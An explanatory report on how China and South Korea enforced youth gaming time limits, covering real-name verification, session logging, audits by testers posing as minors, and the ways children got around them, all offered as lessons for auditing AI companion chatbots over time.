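# Lessons from enforcing youth gaming time limits for auditing AI relationship behavior

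## The limits on young people's gaming, and why they matter for chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a personality and keeps up an emotional or social exchange with its user. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether one has treated a 15-year-old properly over three months. An inspector could open an account, give an age of 15, and talk to the chatbot for an afternoon, and might find no fault in any reply. But the inspector would not learn whether the chatbot was still suggesting breaks in the tenth week, what it wrote on the evening the teenager tried to quit, or whether the teenager relied on it more at the end than at the beginning.

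The regulator is asking about relationship behavior, meaning how a chatbot behaves over a continuing exchange with one user, including how it handles attachment, dependence, breaks and leaving. A rule about this behavior is usually a longitudinal obligation, a duty that an outsider can check only by looking at behavior over time, not at a single exchange or screen. Some recent laws on AI companions contain such duties, and regulators have had little time to learn how to check them.

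Regulators have much longer experience with online games than with chatbots. China has limited minors' play since 2007, and South Korea did so from 2011 until the end of 2021. Both governments made game companies enforce the limits, so the companies had to identify which players were children and, in China, track how long each child had played.

### China's three rules

China's first national limit on minors' gaming reduced their in-game rewards but let them keep playing. In March 2007 the General Administration of Press and Publication (2007), which then regulated games, and seven other official bodies ordered every online game company to have an anti-addiction system, often called the "fatigue system", running by 16 July. The software added up a minor's time online. For the first three hours, which the standard calls "healthy" time, players earned normal rewards. In the fourth and fifth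 hours ("fatigue" time), everything they could earn, from experience points to equipment and virtual currency, fell by half. After five hours they earned nothing, and the count reset only after they had spent five hours offline. On-screen messages appeared every hour in the first stage, every 30 minutes in the second and every 15 minutes in the third.

The officials reasoned that players care most about rewards, so a child who gained nothing by staying online would lose interest in staying. They defended the three-hour threshold partly by pointing out that a game of Go takes two or three hours. Under the reset rule, a child who alternated three hours of play with five hours offline could in theory collect nine hours of full rewards in a day.

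The next rule limited playing time outright. From 1 November 2019, companies could serve players under 18 for no more than 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on statutory holidays, and not at all between 22:00 and 08:00, according to AppInChina's (2019) translation. The same notice capped spending. Children under 8 could not pay for anything, those aged 8 to 15 could add at most 200 yuan a month to their accounts, and those aged 16 and 17 could add at most 400. The notice deliberately made one exception, a trial mode of up to an hour that needed no registration and that a company could offer on the same device only once in 15 days. The legislature then added the night ban to the Minors Protection Law in its 2020 revision, according to the Xiamen Cultural Market Law Enforcement Detachment's case report, *厦门某网络公司在每日二十二时至次日八时向未成年人提供网络游戏服务案*.

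The current rule dates from 1 September 2021. The National Press and Publication Administration's *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (2021) lets companies serve minors only from 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and statutory holidays. It also abolished the trial mode. Minors are now allowed three hours of play in an ordinary week. The size of the cut depends on how one reads the older notice. In *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, the legal scholar Leon Xiao (2021) treats weekends as three-hour days, which puts the earlier allowance at 13.5 hours a week and the reduction at 77.8 percent. The older notice, however, allows three hours only on statutory holidays. On that reading, minors had 10.5 hours in an ordinary week and lost about 71 percent of them. Xiao also points out that the rules still did not cover offline games.

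The regulator tightened the limit when it was less than two years old. Explaining the change in an interview in Zhengzhou Daily (2021), an official of the regulator said that many parents had complained of serious harm to their children's studies and health, and had asked for stricter identity checks and even less playing time. The official also told Xinhua, in *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021), that minors have poor self-control, but that limited play is acceptable because some online games can help a child's development, as sports, programming or chess do. Xiao, reading the regulator's published answers, takes the remaining three hours to be a concession to a minority of parents and teachers who think well of games.

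### South Korea's curfew and its repeal

South Korea's government restricted the time of day when children could play internet games, but not the number of hours. Article 26 of the *Youth Protection Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2014) forbade companies to provide these games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban, which the press called the "shutdown law" or the "Cinderella law", took effect on 20 November 2011. The government wanted to protect children's sleep and health at a time when, according to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (2021), game addiction was becoming a social problem.

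The law met immediate opposition. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2015) report that long debate before its passage had not settled the controversy, which centered on whether the state was infringing teenagers' freedom to play. Game companies and digital content associations challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which upheld it in 2014, according to Global Voices' *South Korea's Late Night Gaming Ban for Kids Ruled Constitutional* (2014). The curfew also caused embarrassment in 2012, when it forced a teenage professional to leave a StarCraft 2 match at a tournament in France at 11:58 p.m., as Kang recalls in *Shutdown Policy, Let There Be No Second Mistake*.

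In 2021, Minecraft, a building game popular with primary school children, was rated adults-only in South Korea because of the curfew. Teenagers who could no longer buy it petitioned the president's office. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction* attributes the end of the law to this shift in focus from business interests to individual choice.

On 25 August 2021 the government announced that it would abolish the curfew. In a joint statement that Bahk quotes, the ministries first said that children had moved to mobile games, which the curfew did not cover, and now used the internet at night mainly for videos and social media. The law had required the responsible minister to review every two years which games the curfew should cover, but mobile games were still not covered a decade later. The ministries also argued that a limit imposed by the state could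 infringe children's right to self-determination. Evidence about what children did at night could not have answered this objection, because it would have applied even if the curfew had worked.

The National Assembly passed the repeal on 11 November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022, according to ungovr's *South Korea*, a reference page on age-verification law. A player under 18, or a parent, can still ask a game company to block certain hours or set a daily maximum, and the company must comply. Under a later edition of the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Youth Protection Act*, companies must also still get a parent's consent before a child under 16 signs up. China published its three-hour weekly limit five days after the South Korean announcement.

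Thailand and Vietnam have also restricted online gaming. Thailand imposed a night curfew in 2003, as Zendle, Flick and colleagues note in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (2023). Vietnam banned online play from 22:00 to 08:00 in 2011. It added limits for players under 18 that took effect on 25 December 2024, according to LawNet's *Limitation on gaming time for individuals under 18 years of age*. These players may spend up to 60 minutes a day on any one game and, VietNamNet reports, 180 minutes a day across all the games of one company. A draft amendment from July 2026 would replace these limits with a total of 60 minutes a day for players under 16, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam proposes capping online gaming time for under-16s at 60 minutes*.

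### What the limits were for, and whether heavy play is a disorder

Officials repeatedly cite sleep, health, schoolwork and addiction as reasons for the limits, but these reasons don't all depend on the same evidence. A night curfew is justified if children playing at 2 a.m. are missing sleep, while a cap on daily hours requires evidence that long play harms children or crowds out study and rest. The argument over "gaming disorder" therefore matters for the daily cap.

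In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "Internet Gaming Disorder" as a condition for future study. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) included gaming disorder in its *International Classification of Diseases*. According to Zendle and colleagues' summary of the debate, researchers who support the diagnosis see gaming disorder as a widespread behavioral addiction associated with isolation, mental illness and low satisfaction with life. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) add poorer marks at school, which they attribute to lost time and bad sleep.

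Critics call this the latest in a series of panics about technology, and they think the questionnaires behind it exaggerate how many players are in real distress. They argue that heavy play is more often a symptom of another problem, or a way of coping with one, and can even relieve stress. They also cite large studies in which total playtime explained little of the variation in well-being.

The prevalence figures give the critics some support. Yang and colleagues cite one estimate of 4.6 percent for adolescents and another of 17.0 percent for adolescents in China. They attribute the spread to the lack of a standard definition and to differences in samples and methods. Researchers also disagree on what counts as heavy play. Zendle and colleagues found one study that set the threshold at two hours a day and another that set it above 30 hours a week. Their own threshold was more than four hours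 a day on six days a week. A teenager who plays two and a half hours every day is a heavy player only by the first measure.

Playing time also doesn't distinguish people with gaming problems from keen players, since both might play for the same number of hours. Zendle and colleagues point to interview research in which people with gaming problems described play that got in the way of the life they wanted, while competitive players who trained intensively described it as part of the life they wanted.

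The dispute has continued in court. On 27 November 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the identity checks that games there still require. The majority cited the WHO's classification and called excessive gaming among minors a social problem that needs an institutional response. The dissent argued that nobody has clearly shown that excessive gaming directly causes the harms attributed to it, and that preventing addiction is therefore not a legitimate aim for the state. *Minors' Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), a statement by Open Net Korea, which sides with the dissent, reports both opinions.

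### Why the comparison is useful

Governments rarely require a whole industry to limit how long people use its products, keep the rule in force for years and then have independent researchers study the result. China did so with its limits on young people's gaming. The limits also put the burden on companies, as AI companion laws tend to do. In *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, an earlier commentary on the 2019 notice, Xiao observes that the notice places every obligation on companies and none on players. An official told Xinhua that in 2020 China's regulator had checked more than 10,000 games and had admonished or otherwise dealt with more than 50 companies.

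The rules differ a good deal, though, in how long an inspector must watch before a breach can show.

| Rule | Players | Limit | Shortest test that could expose a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, from July 2007 | Under 18 | Rewards halve after 3 hours and stop after 5 | More than 3 hours of play |
| China, from November 2019 | Under 18 | 1.5 hours a day, 3 on statutory holidays; none from 22:00 to 08:00 | More than 1.5 hours of play on an ordinary day; for the night ban, one login after 22:00 |
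| China, from September 2021 | Under 18 | Only 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, weekends and statutory holidays | One login outside the permitted hour |
| South Korea, November 2011 to December 2021 | Under 16 | None from midnight to 06:00 | One login after midnight |

China's 2021 rule is the strictest of the four and among the easiest to test, because it sets the times when children may play instead of capping their total minutes. An inspector can test it by trying to log in with a child's account on a Tuesday afternoon. A successful login exposes a breach, but a refused one shows only that the game blocked that account at that moment. Finding out whether a company kept children out night after night, including those using accounts registered to adults, still requires checking many players over a long period.

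The Chinese rule closest to the three-month question is the monthly spending cap, which an inspector can verify only by following an account for weeks. Even then, the inspector is adding up sums of money. A chatbot's duty to suggest breaks is similarly concrete, since a break message either appears after the set time or does not, and the on-screen warnings of 2007 are a direct precedent. The gaming regulators wanted less addiction and more sleep, but they held companies responsible only for playing time, rewards and spending. A law that forbids a chatbot to foster dependence holds the company responsible for something close to the goal itself, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

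The other weak point is researchers' access to records. Under the 2019 rule, each company kept its own count of how long its underage users played, and Zendle and colleagues report that independent researchers never received those counts. Researchers have had to judge the limits from substitutes such as app revenue, teenagers' own estimates, and logs that do not record players' ages.

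## How game companies checked age and counted minutes

A game company can limit children's play only if it knows which players are children. China relies on real-name verification, which matches an account to a legal name and identity number, and so to a date of birth. It introduced this for PC games around 2007, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski, and for years companies ran their own checks. Tencent, China's largest game company, gave developers a ready-made registration screen to build into their games. Children got around these checks easily. In *Clarifications on "Notice on Preventing Minors from Addiction to Online Games"*, an interview translated by Kuhns (2019), an official from the regulator admitted that players could still register with a phone number or a WeChat account, and that many children used their parents'.

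The regulator responded by building a national verification system that every company has to consult. An official told Xinhua, in an interview that Zhengzhou Daily reprinted, that all lawfully operating games had connected to it by August 2021. A notice from the National Press and Publication Administration that month made the connection compulsory.

Three technical documents from early 2021 describe how the system was meant to work. Officials wrote them for the programmers who had to connect each game to it, so they are good evidence of what companies had to build but much weaker evidence of what companies did.

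### From a name to a date of birth

A new player types in a legal name and an 18-digit identity number. The company's server sends both to the national system, together with a code for the game. The *Interface Specification* (2021), issued by the information centre of the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, lists three possible results: verified, still checking, or failed. A reply should take about a third of a second.

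A verified player also receives a 38-character identifier. The reply has no separate field that marks the player as a minor. Instead, the first six characters hold the player's date of birth, written in base 26, with the digits 0 to 9 followed by the letters a to p for 10 to 25. The specification's sample identifier begins with "1hpfml", which converts as follows:

1×26⁵ + 17×26⁴ + 25×26³ + 15×26² + 22×26 + 21 = 20,100,101

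That is 1 January 2010, written as year, month and day. The company itself has to calculate that this player was 11 in February 2021 and apply a minor's limits to the account. Because it has the birth date rather than just a yes or no, it can also lift the limits on the player's 18th birthday without asking again.

The other 32 characters identify the person rather than the account. According to the information centre's *User Manual for Companies* (2021), every company receives the same identifier for the same person, however many games that person plays. Officials can therefore link one child's records from different companies.

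In an FAQ from the same period, officials told companies that verified players did not need to repeat the check at later logins. A player could also verify any number of accounts with one identity number, although the company had to add up the time played on all of them. The system covered only holders of mainland identity cards. Everyone else had to send the company a photograph of an identity document and another of themselves holding it, which the company kept on file.

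Some checks could take up to 48 hours. Officials told companies to let players register, log in and even pay while they waited, and said that companies could suspend the limits for them. If the result arrived while a child was playing, the company could wait until the next login to apply it. Players could also carry on as normal if the national system broke down. Officials had accepted that some children would get in so that adults would not be kept out, though the FAQ describes unfinished checks as rare, so the gap may have been small. The August 2021 notice does not mention unfinished checks.

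### The timer and the record sent back

The national system verified identities and collected log-on and log-off times, but it did not log anyone out. Officials repeated this several times in the FAQ because companies kept asking whether they could now switch off their own controls. Each company still had to run the timer, end the session and cap spending.

Companies report only two events, a player coming online and a player going offline. Under the specification, each report must include the time, a session label and the player's identifier, and must reach the national system within three minutes. Companies must report adults' sessions as well as children's. When players get a game through a phone maker's app store, the store and the game's operator divide the work. In early 2021, the store usually verified identities and the operator reported sessions.

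The reports omit everything that happens between logging on and logging off, including on-screen warnings and payments. A refused login produces no report, so the national record cannot show how often a company blocked children from logging in.

Companies cannot read this record, even the part they supplied. The manual lists two kinds of user, game operators and distributors, and says the system gives them no way to look up a player's hours. It also lists collecting and analyzing playing time among the system's main tasks, which leaves government officials to read the record.

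The recorded times are also less exact than they look. A server often can't detect when someone has stopped playing on a phone, because the player may switch to another app or lose their connection. Many mobile games therefore rely on a "heartbeat", a signal that the app sends at intervals, and treat the player as offline once it stops. One company told officials that its method was always off by five minutes, a twelfth of the hour that children may now play, and the officials accepted this for the time being.

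Late reports could put false times in the national record. The system rejected any event more than three minutes old, so officials advised companies that missed the deadline to add the delay to the recorded times and send the report again. A child who logged off at 21:00 could then appear to have logged off at 21:10. An auditor with only that record could not tell whether the company had let the child play ten minutes too long.

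### A Friday evening

Suppose a 15-year-old, verified under her own name, opens a game at 20:40 on a Friday under the current rule. The company reads her date of birth from the stored identifier, finds that she is a minor, and checks the time. Minors may play from 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, so the company lets her in and reports that she has come online. At 21:00 the company's software ends her session, and the company reports that she has gone offline. She has played for 20 minutes and can't use the other 40 later.

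She then tries another game from the same company and one from a different company. Both block her because it is past 21:00. Neither company needs to check whether she has already played that evening, because the permitted hour is the same everywhere.

The 2019 rule worked quite differently, because it capped minutes as well as setting a night ban. An official said in the interview that Kuhns translated that the regulator planned to exchange playing times between platforms and so limit each child's total. In early 2021 this had not happened. Asked whether a child's time added up across games, officials answered in the FAQ that it did so within one platform "for now", and would later do so across all platforms. (Two shorter answers in the same document state only that time adds up across all games.)

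On an ordinary Friday under that rule, the same girl could have played one company's games from 17:00 until her 90 minutes ran out at 18:30. She could then have played a second company's games until 20:00, a third's until 21:30 and a fourth's until the night ban began at 22:00. She would have played for five hours without any of the four companies breaking the rule as officials then applied it.

| Limit | Across one company's games | Across different companies |
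|---|---|---|
| Daily playing time, 2019 rule | Adds up | Did not add up in early 2021 |
| Night ban, 22:00 to 08:00 | Same hours in every game | Same hours at every company |
| Permitted hour, 2021 rule | Same hour in every game | Same hour at every company |
| Monthly spending | Adds up | Does not add up |

The 2021 rule thus removed the need to share records, because companies no longer had to know how long a child had played elsewhere and the regulator no longer had to add up the minutes. This made the limit easier to enforce, but it also removed a practical reason to build the shared count that officials had promised in 2019.

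### Spending caps and the end of guest mode

Companies still have to count spending. The 2019 notice bans payments by children under 8. It limits children aged 8 to 15 to 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan per month, and those aged 16 and 17 to 100 yuan per payment and 400 yuan per month. According to the interview that Kuhns translated, the regulator based these amounts partly on the ages at which Chinese civil law recognizes a child's capacity to make decisions, and partly on surveys of what parents would accept.

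The caps apply to payments to "the same online game company", in AppInChina's translation of the notice, so a 15-year-old who plays games from four companies can spend 800 yuan a month. The national system receives no payment data, so officials cannot use it to check whether even one company enforces the cap. An inspector can test the monthly cap in a day by making four payments of 50 yuan from a 15-year-old's account and then trying a fifth. But officials would need the company's payment records to find out whether it applied the cap to all its young players.

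Until September 2021 a child could also avoid the identity check for a while by playing as a guest, though without making payments. Companies reported guest sessions to the national system under a device code, so the record showed which device was used but not the player's age. The 2021 notice banned guest play. In May 2022 none of 20 popular mobile games still offered it, according to 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院's *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022), a review by the Southern Finance media group's research institute.

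### Licenses, inspections and penalties

Licensing is the state's strongest means of controlling game companies. Article 75 of the Minors Protection Law requires companies to get government approval before operating an online game, and Harris Sliwoski notes that a game must have a built-in anti-addiction mechanism to be approved.

The checks for registering a game with the national system were fairly light, however. According to the manual, a company had to upload its license document and pictures of the game's main screen and identity screen. It also had to pass tests of the connection between its server and the national system. It could pass these by exchanging messages in the right format, even if its game never logged a child out.

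Inspectors checked whether games applied the limits. They found more than 1,000 problems in 2020, according to the Xinhua interview in Zhengzhou Daily, and the regulator promised to inspect the companies one by one after the 2021 notice.

In one such inspection, officers in Xiamen remotely tested a game platform between 22:30 and 23:05 on 18 April 2023. They found that a minor's account could play and pay in three of its games. The company had built an anti-addiction system but had not really put it to use, according to the case report by the Xiamen Cultural Market Law Enforcement Detachment. In June the detachment gave the company a warning and fined it 100,000 yuan, and fined its legal representative 10,000 yuan.

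Both fines were the lowest that Article 127 of the law allows. A company that made less than one million yuan from the violation faces a fine of between 100,000 and one million yuan. If it made more, the authorities can confiscate the money and fine the company up to ten times that amount. In serious cases they can suspend the business or revoke its license.

The officers in Xiamen needed only 35 minutes, because a single login is enough to test a night ban. They were following up a lead from routine inspections, and they did not mention the national log-on records in their report. If the company had reported its sessions as required, those records would already have included any child who had played there late at night. One case can't show how often officials use the data, but here they established the breach by posing as a player, which an outsider could also have done.

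On 8 September 2021, a week after the new limit took effect, four authorities, including the Propaganda Department and the internet regulator, summoned Tencent, NetEase and other leading game companies and platforms (China Daily, 2021). The government recognized that the limits also depended on businesses that made no games. Platforms that rent out or sell game accounts had to attend too, according to the Southern Finance institute, and the officials told those present not to offer such trades to minors in any form.

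That same month the industry association's games committee and 213 companies issued a self-discipline pact. The signatories promised to follow the official rules, identify players accurately, resist harmful content and report violations. The pact also called for anti-addiction settings and parental controls in single-player and console games, with an identity check at download or purchase, although the state's time limits did not cover offline games. By the industry's annual conference later that year, 411 companies had signed. The signatures show how many companies wanted to be seen to comply after the summons, but they don't show whether those companies complied.

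### Minutes on an account, not minutes by a child

If every part of this system works, officials know whose name is on each account and how long it was online, to within a few minutes, but not who was holding the phone. If a father verifies an account and hands his phone to his daughter, the record is the same as if he had played the game himself.

The regulator's official told Xinhua, in the interview that Zhengzhou Daily carried, that some children used their parents' identity details or bought those of other adults, and that this was an important reason the limits failed to work as intended. Companies could try to catch these children with a face check, which uses a camera to test whether the player is the adult the account belongs to, but Xiao points out that the 2021 notice did not require one. The official asked parents to supervise their children more closely and schools to teach students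 the rules.

This weakness affects coverage, the share of the people a rule is meant to protect who actually receive its safeguard. Suppose that 100 children play a game and 60 of them use adults' accounts, so the national record lists them as adults. If the company logs out the other 40 on time every night, its records for verified minors will be perfect, but its coverage will be only 40%.

A similar log for AI companions would have the same gap, and it would give a regulator only part of the information they would want. It could show that a 15-year-old's account was online for 30 minutes a night in the first week and two hours a night in the twelfth, but not whether the chatbot had suggested a break or what it had written when she tried to leave.

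Even so, the Chinese log would be very useful to researchers because it tracks the same person across games and companies for years, but the government has not opened it to independent researchers. According to a briefing on the Zhengzhou government's website, a national regulation has required online services to publish a yearly report on their work against addiction since January 2024, but the companies write these reports themselves.

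Researchers outside the system have had to use much less precise data. Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, an economic study of the 2021 limit, had only a commercial firm's estimates of each iPhone app's downloads and revenue. Wang could not observe the number of active players and had to infer it from revenue. If a game's revenue falls after the limit, children may have stopped playing, or they may still play but spend less. The national log could show which happened, at least for children who play under their own names.

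## Tests by outsiders posing as underage players

Outsiders can check whether a game blocks children without access to the national log, by posing as a child and trying to play. In a declared-minor test, the tester registers with a child's identity and sees whether the limits apply. In an evasion test, the tester tries to get around the limits as a child would, for example by using an account that an adult has already verified. The Xiamen officers ran a declared-minor test when they logged in with a minor's account after 22:00.

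The Southern Finance institute ran both tests on 20 popular mobile games from 9 to 15 May 2022. It had audited the same games in 2021, shortly before the three-hour weekly limit, but did not test evasion systematically that time. In 2022 it found that every game that admitted minors held players registered as minors to the permitted hours. It also concluded that a child with an adult's account could play 17 of the 20 games at any hour.

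### How the researchers tested the games

The researchers chose games based on app-store download rankings and children's interests. They borrowed the names and identity cards of two children, aged 5 and 16, and used them to register, play and pay. They recorded video and took screenshots throughout. The test week ran from Monday to Sunday, so it included all three hours when minors could lawfully play.

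The researchers scored each game out of 100 for its safeguards before, during and after play. Before play, they looked at whether the game checked identity and involved a parent. During play, they tested the time limits, the spending caps and whether the game hid unsuitable content from minors. After play, they posed as parents or relatives and tried to reach customer service and claim a refund.

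To align their standards, all four researchers scored Honor of Kings and Shining Nikki, and the institute reports that their scores for each game differed by less than five points. They split the other 18 games, with one researcher scoring each. The institute acknowledged that personal impressions might have affected the scores, so a gap of two or three points between games means little.

### What happened to declared minors

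Two games, Mole's World and Mr Love: Queen's Choice, refused to register anyone under 18. The other 18 blocked both children outside the permitted hours. They also all barred the 5-year-old from paying and held the 16-year-old to the legal spending caps. The researchers had no identity for a child aged 8 to 15, so they did not test the lower caps for that age group.

This was an improvement on 2021, when the audit found that Arknights and AFK Arena did not require minors to verify their identity. After a guest had played AFK Arena for 60 minutes, the game neither asked for identity details nor ended the session.

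### What happened with adults' accounts

For the evasion test, the researchers searched a leading shopping site for each game's name plus terms like "rent account" and "buy account". Most starter accounts cost less than 20 yuan, and most rentals cost between 2 and 10 yuan an hour. The listings stated that buyers had to be 18, but nobody checked the researchers' ages.

Some shops sold NetEase email accounts already linked to an adult's identity, often in bundles of several dozen. The researchers used one of these accounts to enter Onmyoji, Minecraft and Tom and Jerry, all NetEase games, without further checks. These are the only successful logins the institute describes in detail. For the other 14 games, it reports that accounts were easy to find and would let a child play without limits, which is weaker evidence.

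The three exceptions were the Tencent games Honor of Kings, Peacekeeper Elite and Naruto. The institute credits their face checks, but its account of the test does not quite support this. The researchers tried several rental shops, which charged between 8 and 20 yuan, and received an app for logging in to the rented account. The app then asked them to verify their own identity. When they asked the seller for help, the seller replied that minors could not use the app.

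The obstacle the researchers describe was therefore the rental app, not a face check. In September 2021, journalists from the same team had found that a rental shop's staff would help customers get past the face check in Honor of Kings. Tencent had since gone to court and acted against rental services on shopping sites, so sellers may have become more careful. The researchers do not report entering an adult's details into the app, as a determined child might have done.

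### How a rising score can hide an open bypass

The average score rose from 62.65 in 2021 to 71.33 in 2022, but the institute treated account buying and rental as a "special item" outside the three scored stages. A game therefore lost no points if a child could get around its limits by cheaply buying or renting an account.

| Game | 2022 score | Declared minors | Adult's account outside permitted hours |
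|---|---|---|---|
| Honor of Kings | 85 | Limits applied | Researchers could not get in |
| Naruto | 83 | Limits applied | Researchers could not get in |
| Minecraft | 80 | Limits applied | Open |
| Onmyoji | 80 | Limits applied | Open |
| Arknights | 55 | Limits applied | Open |
| Mole's World | Not scored | Could not register | Open |

Naruto scored only three points more than Minecraft, although the researchers could get around the limits in Minecraft but not in Naruto. All 18 games passed on time limits and spending caps, so these cannot explain the wide range of scores. A game with 85 points differed from one with 53 mostly in how it dealt with parents, content, complaints and refunds. Arknights, for instance, offered no way to contact customer service from inside the game.

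Some of these features also depend on the identity check. The researchers praised Minecraft for a protective mode that warns minors before combative play, and the game turns it on automatically for declared minors. A child who uses an adult's account gets neither the time limit nor the automatic protection.

The scores depend heavily on the weighting. If the institute had given a fifth of the marks to the evasion test, all or nothing, and scaled down the rest, Naruto would have risen to about 86 and Minecraft would have fallen to 64. The average would have been about 60 instead of 71. If the institute published the evasion result separately from the other marks, it would not have to decide how many points for customer service can make up for a working way around the limits.

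The games had improved since 2021, but the rise in the average is a poor measure of how much. In 2022 the institute revised its criteria and calculated the average without the two games that barred minors. AFK Arena's rise from 25 points to 72 alone added more than two points to the average.

### The objection to barring minors

A company can easily pass a declared-minor test by refusing to admit minors at all. The institute understood why two companies had done this but compared it to giving up food for fear of choking. It argued that children have a right to play as well as to protection, and that companies should help them form healthy habits. It preferred adjustments such as replacing unsuitable material and suspending chat for younger players.

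The evasion test is another reason to doubt such bans. The institute counted both games among the 17 that children could enter with an adult's account. Children who obey the ban cannot play at all, but those who get in this way have an adult's playing hours and spending limits.

In July 2026, CCTV reported that a 13-year-old girl in Ningbo had misused an identity card to register for an adults-only romance game and spent more than 7,000 yuan in three months. After her mother took control of the account, the girl bought another one online and kept playing, bringing her total spending to nearly 30,000 yuan. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

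### What a pass or a failure proves

A failed declared-minor test is strong evidence against a company, because the company had a child's date of birth and let the user play anyway. It cannot blame a parent or an account seller. A pass is much weaker evidence of compliance, since the test covers one account on one occasion and leaves out every child who plays on an adult's account.

An evasion test can reveal that gap but not its size. The researchers got into a game with a rented account, which showed that this route existed and what it cost, but not how many children used it. It also did not prove that the company had broken a rule, because the 2021 notice did not require face checks. Failing to get in is weak evidence of security, because children may have more time than testers, may know other methods, and can learn from classmates.

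The 2022 audit covered a single week, so it could not show whether a game enforced the limits all year. The institute's figures also conflict. In one passage, it puts the number of games open to bought accounts at 19, even though it has just excluded three of the 20. Elsewhere it gives 17, which fits the rest of its account.

The institute's report is also inconsistent about the declared-minor result. In the detailed findings, all 18 games enforced the hours and spending caps, but the summary lists Mini World, one of the 18, as an exception. The institute gives no example of Mini World failing to enforce the caps, so the exception may be an editing mistake, though a reader would need the recordings to be sure.

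### Less popular games and other versions

The sample is a bigger problem, because popular games belong mostly to companies that regulators and journalists watch closely, and smaller operators may behave differently. The three games that failed the Xiamen test were on a small platform. In *张某未经批准擅自上网出版网络游戏案*, the Xiamen detachment also describes an unlicensed game with no anti-addiction system that one man ran from a rented server. Officers began investigating it in October 2024 after a tip from the culture ministry. Such cases become public because somebody found a breach, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but an audit of 20 popular games would have missed all of them.

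Small games inside social and video apps are another gap. A lawyer told the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024) that these games often rely on the identity check the user already passed on the host app, and often set no time limit. She also said some developers hide that their program is a game. *谁解除了网络未成年人模式* (重庆晨报, 2025) reports that a 9-year-old spent 4,769 yuan in a game inside the payment app Alipay. The parent said the child logged in with one tap through the parent's Alipay account, without a face check.

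A larger academic audit gives a better idea of how often companies skip the identity check. In *Video game age rating, age assurance, and identity verification in Mainland China*, Xiao, Xiong and Huang (2025) examined account creation in the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. They took the mainland sample from the ranking of 5 January 2024, according to Xiao's *Video Game Age Rating, Age Assurance, and Identity Verification Policy Implementation*. Ninety-five of the games verified identity, and five broke the rules by letting users play without it.

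Xiao and colleagues measured whether an identity check appeared, but not whether the game later logged a child out. They also judged the usual check easy to get around. Their result is a simple count, unlike the institute's scores, and they posted their screenshots online so that others can verify it.

The institute found no failures among the 18 games it tested. But even if 5 percent of all games failed to enforce the hours, a random sample of 18 would contain no failures about 40 percent of the time (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40). The institute chose popular games rather than a random sample, so its result is even weaker evidence about the market as a whole.

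Even so, mainland companies check identity far more often than companies elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues found no identity verification in the Japanese games they examined, though 56 percent asked players to state their age or confirm they were old enough. Just over a third of the games in Britain and 9 percent of those in Taiwan did something similar. If a game accepts whatever age a player gives, a child can lie instead of renting an account.

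### How the results changed after 2022

The institute has repeated its audit, and scores have kept rising. The average reached 79.1 in the fourth round in 2024, up 3.5 points from the year before, according to 中国网's news report *机构发布24年手游防沉迷测评* (2024). All 20 games enforced the time and spending limits, and Honor of Kings tied for first place with 95 points. The list of games had changed since 2022, so the scores do not track a fixed set of products.

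In 2024 the researchers also found a gap unrelated to account rental, in the versions of many games that phone makers offer through their own app stores. In one store, nine games showed no identity prompt, so a child could enter using the adult registration already on the phone. Other versions asked for identity details but rejected a minor's because they did not match the phone account owner's, then asked the player to enter different ones. The researchers considered this indirect encouragement to use an adult's identity. Tencent's games had no such versions.

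The 2022 audit could not have found this problem. To keep differences between stores from affecting the scores, the researchers downloaded every Android game from its company's own website and every iPhone game from Apple's store. This left out versions that children use. The Shanghai consumer council had already warned about the phone makers' versions in September 2023.

A summary of the institute's 2026 test round in 21世纪经济报道's *20款手游未保机制测评* (2026) highlights a new Tencent feature that uses AI to help parents manage the number of game accounts under their names, along with playing time and spending. The feature would not cover an account rented from a stranger, because that account would not be under the parent's name.

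That year, CCTV reporters found that sellers were still offering already verified game accounts. When the reporters asked whether a minor could use one for a romance game, some sellers replied that nobody would check the buyer's age, according to 观察者网's *13岁女孩花3万元玩乙游* (2026). This is weaker evidence than logging in with one of the accounts would have been, because the reporters only asked.

Another press investigation that July, published by 华龙网 in *18岁儿子沉迷游戏吞下18粒退烧药，父亲诉四大游戏公司索赔10元* (2026), found adults' accounts freely on sale and concluded that face checks were useless in practice. In October, 南都N视频 (2026) reported in *"裸奔"的云电脑* that cloud computers, which run a game remotely and stream it to the player's screen, offered instant play on rented accounts for 1.4 yuan.

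## Borrowed identities, rented accounts and face checks

Besides getting adults' accounts from online shops, children use a relative's identity or phone, get an adult to pass a face check for them, or play games that don't enforce the limits. Most of the evidence about these routes comes from court cases, prosecutions, press investigations and Tencent's announcements. It is good evidence of how the routes work and who gains or loses from them, but poor evidence of how many children use each one, because families seldom go to court or a newspaper unless a child has lost a great deal of time or money. Surveys are better for estimating those numbers.

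### Relatives' identities and phones

In one case from the July 2026 investigation in 华龙网, a father in Henan province is suing four game companies for 10 yuan in damages and wants them to close the gaps in their checks. He says his son escaped the limits completely by using an account registered with his sister's identity card. On one gaming platform, the son's account page lists 1,868 hours of play since March 2024, an average of 2.44 hours a day, or about 17 hours a week. Until he turned 18 in January 2026, an account in his own name would have limited him to three hours in an ordinary week.

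The father had worked away from home for years and only realized how much his son played after moving back in 2025. He accepts part of the blame but thinks the companies deserve more of it.

Some children have tried to trick their grandparents into registering accounts for them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent in a quandary about verification workarounds*. A game's identity check cannot detect this, because the grandparent entered their own real name and number.

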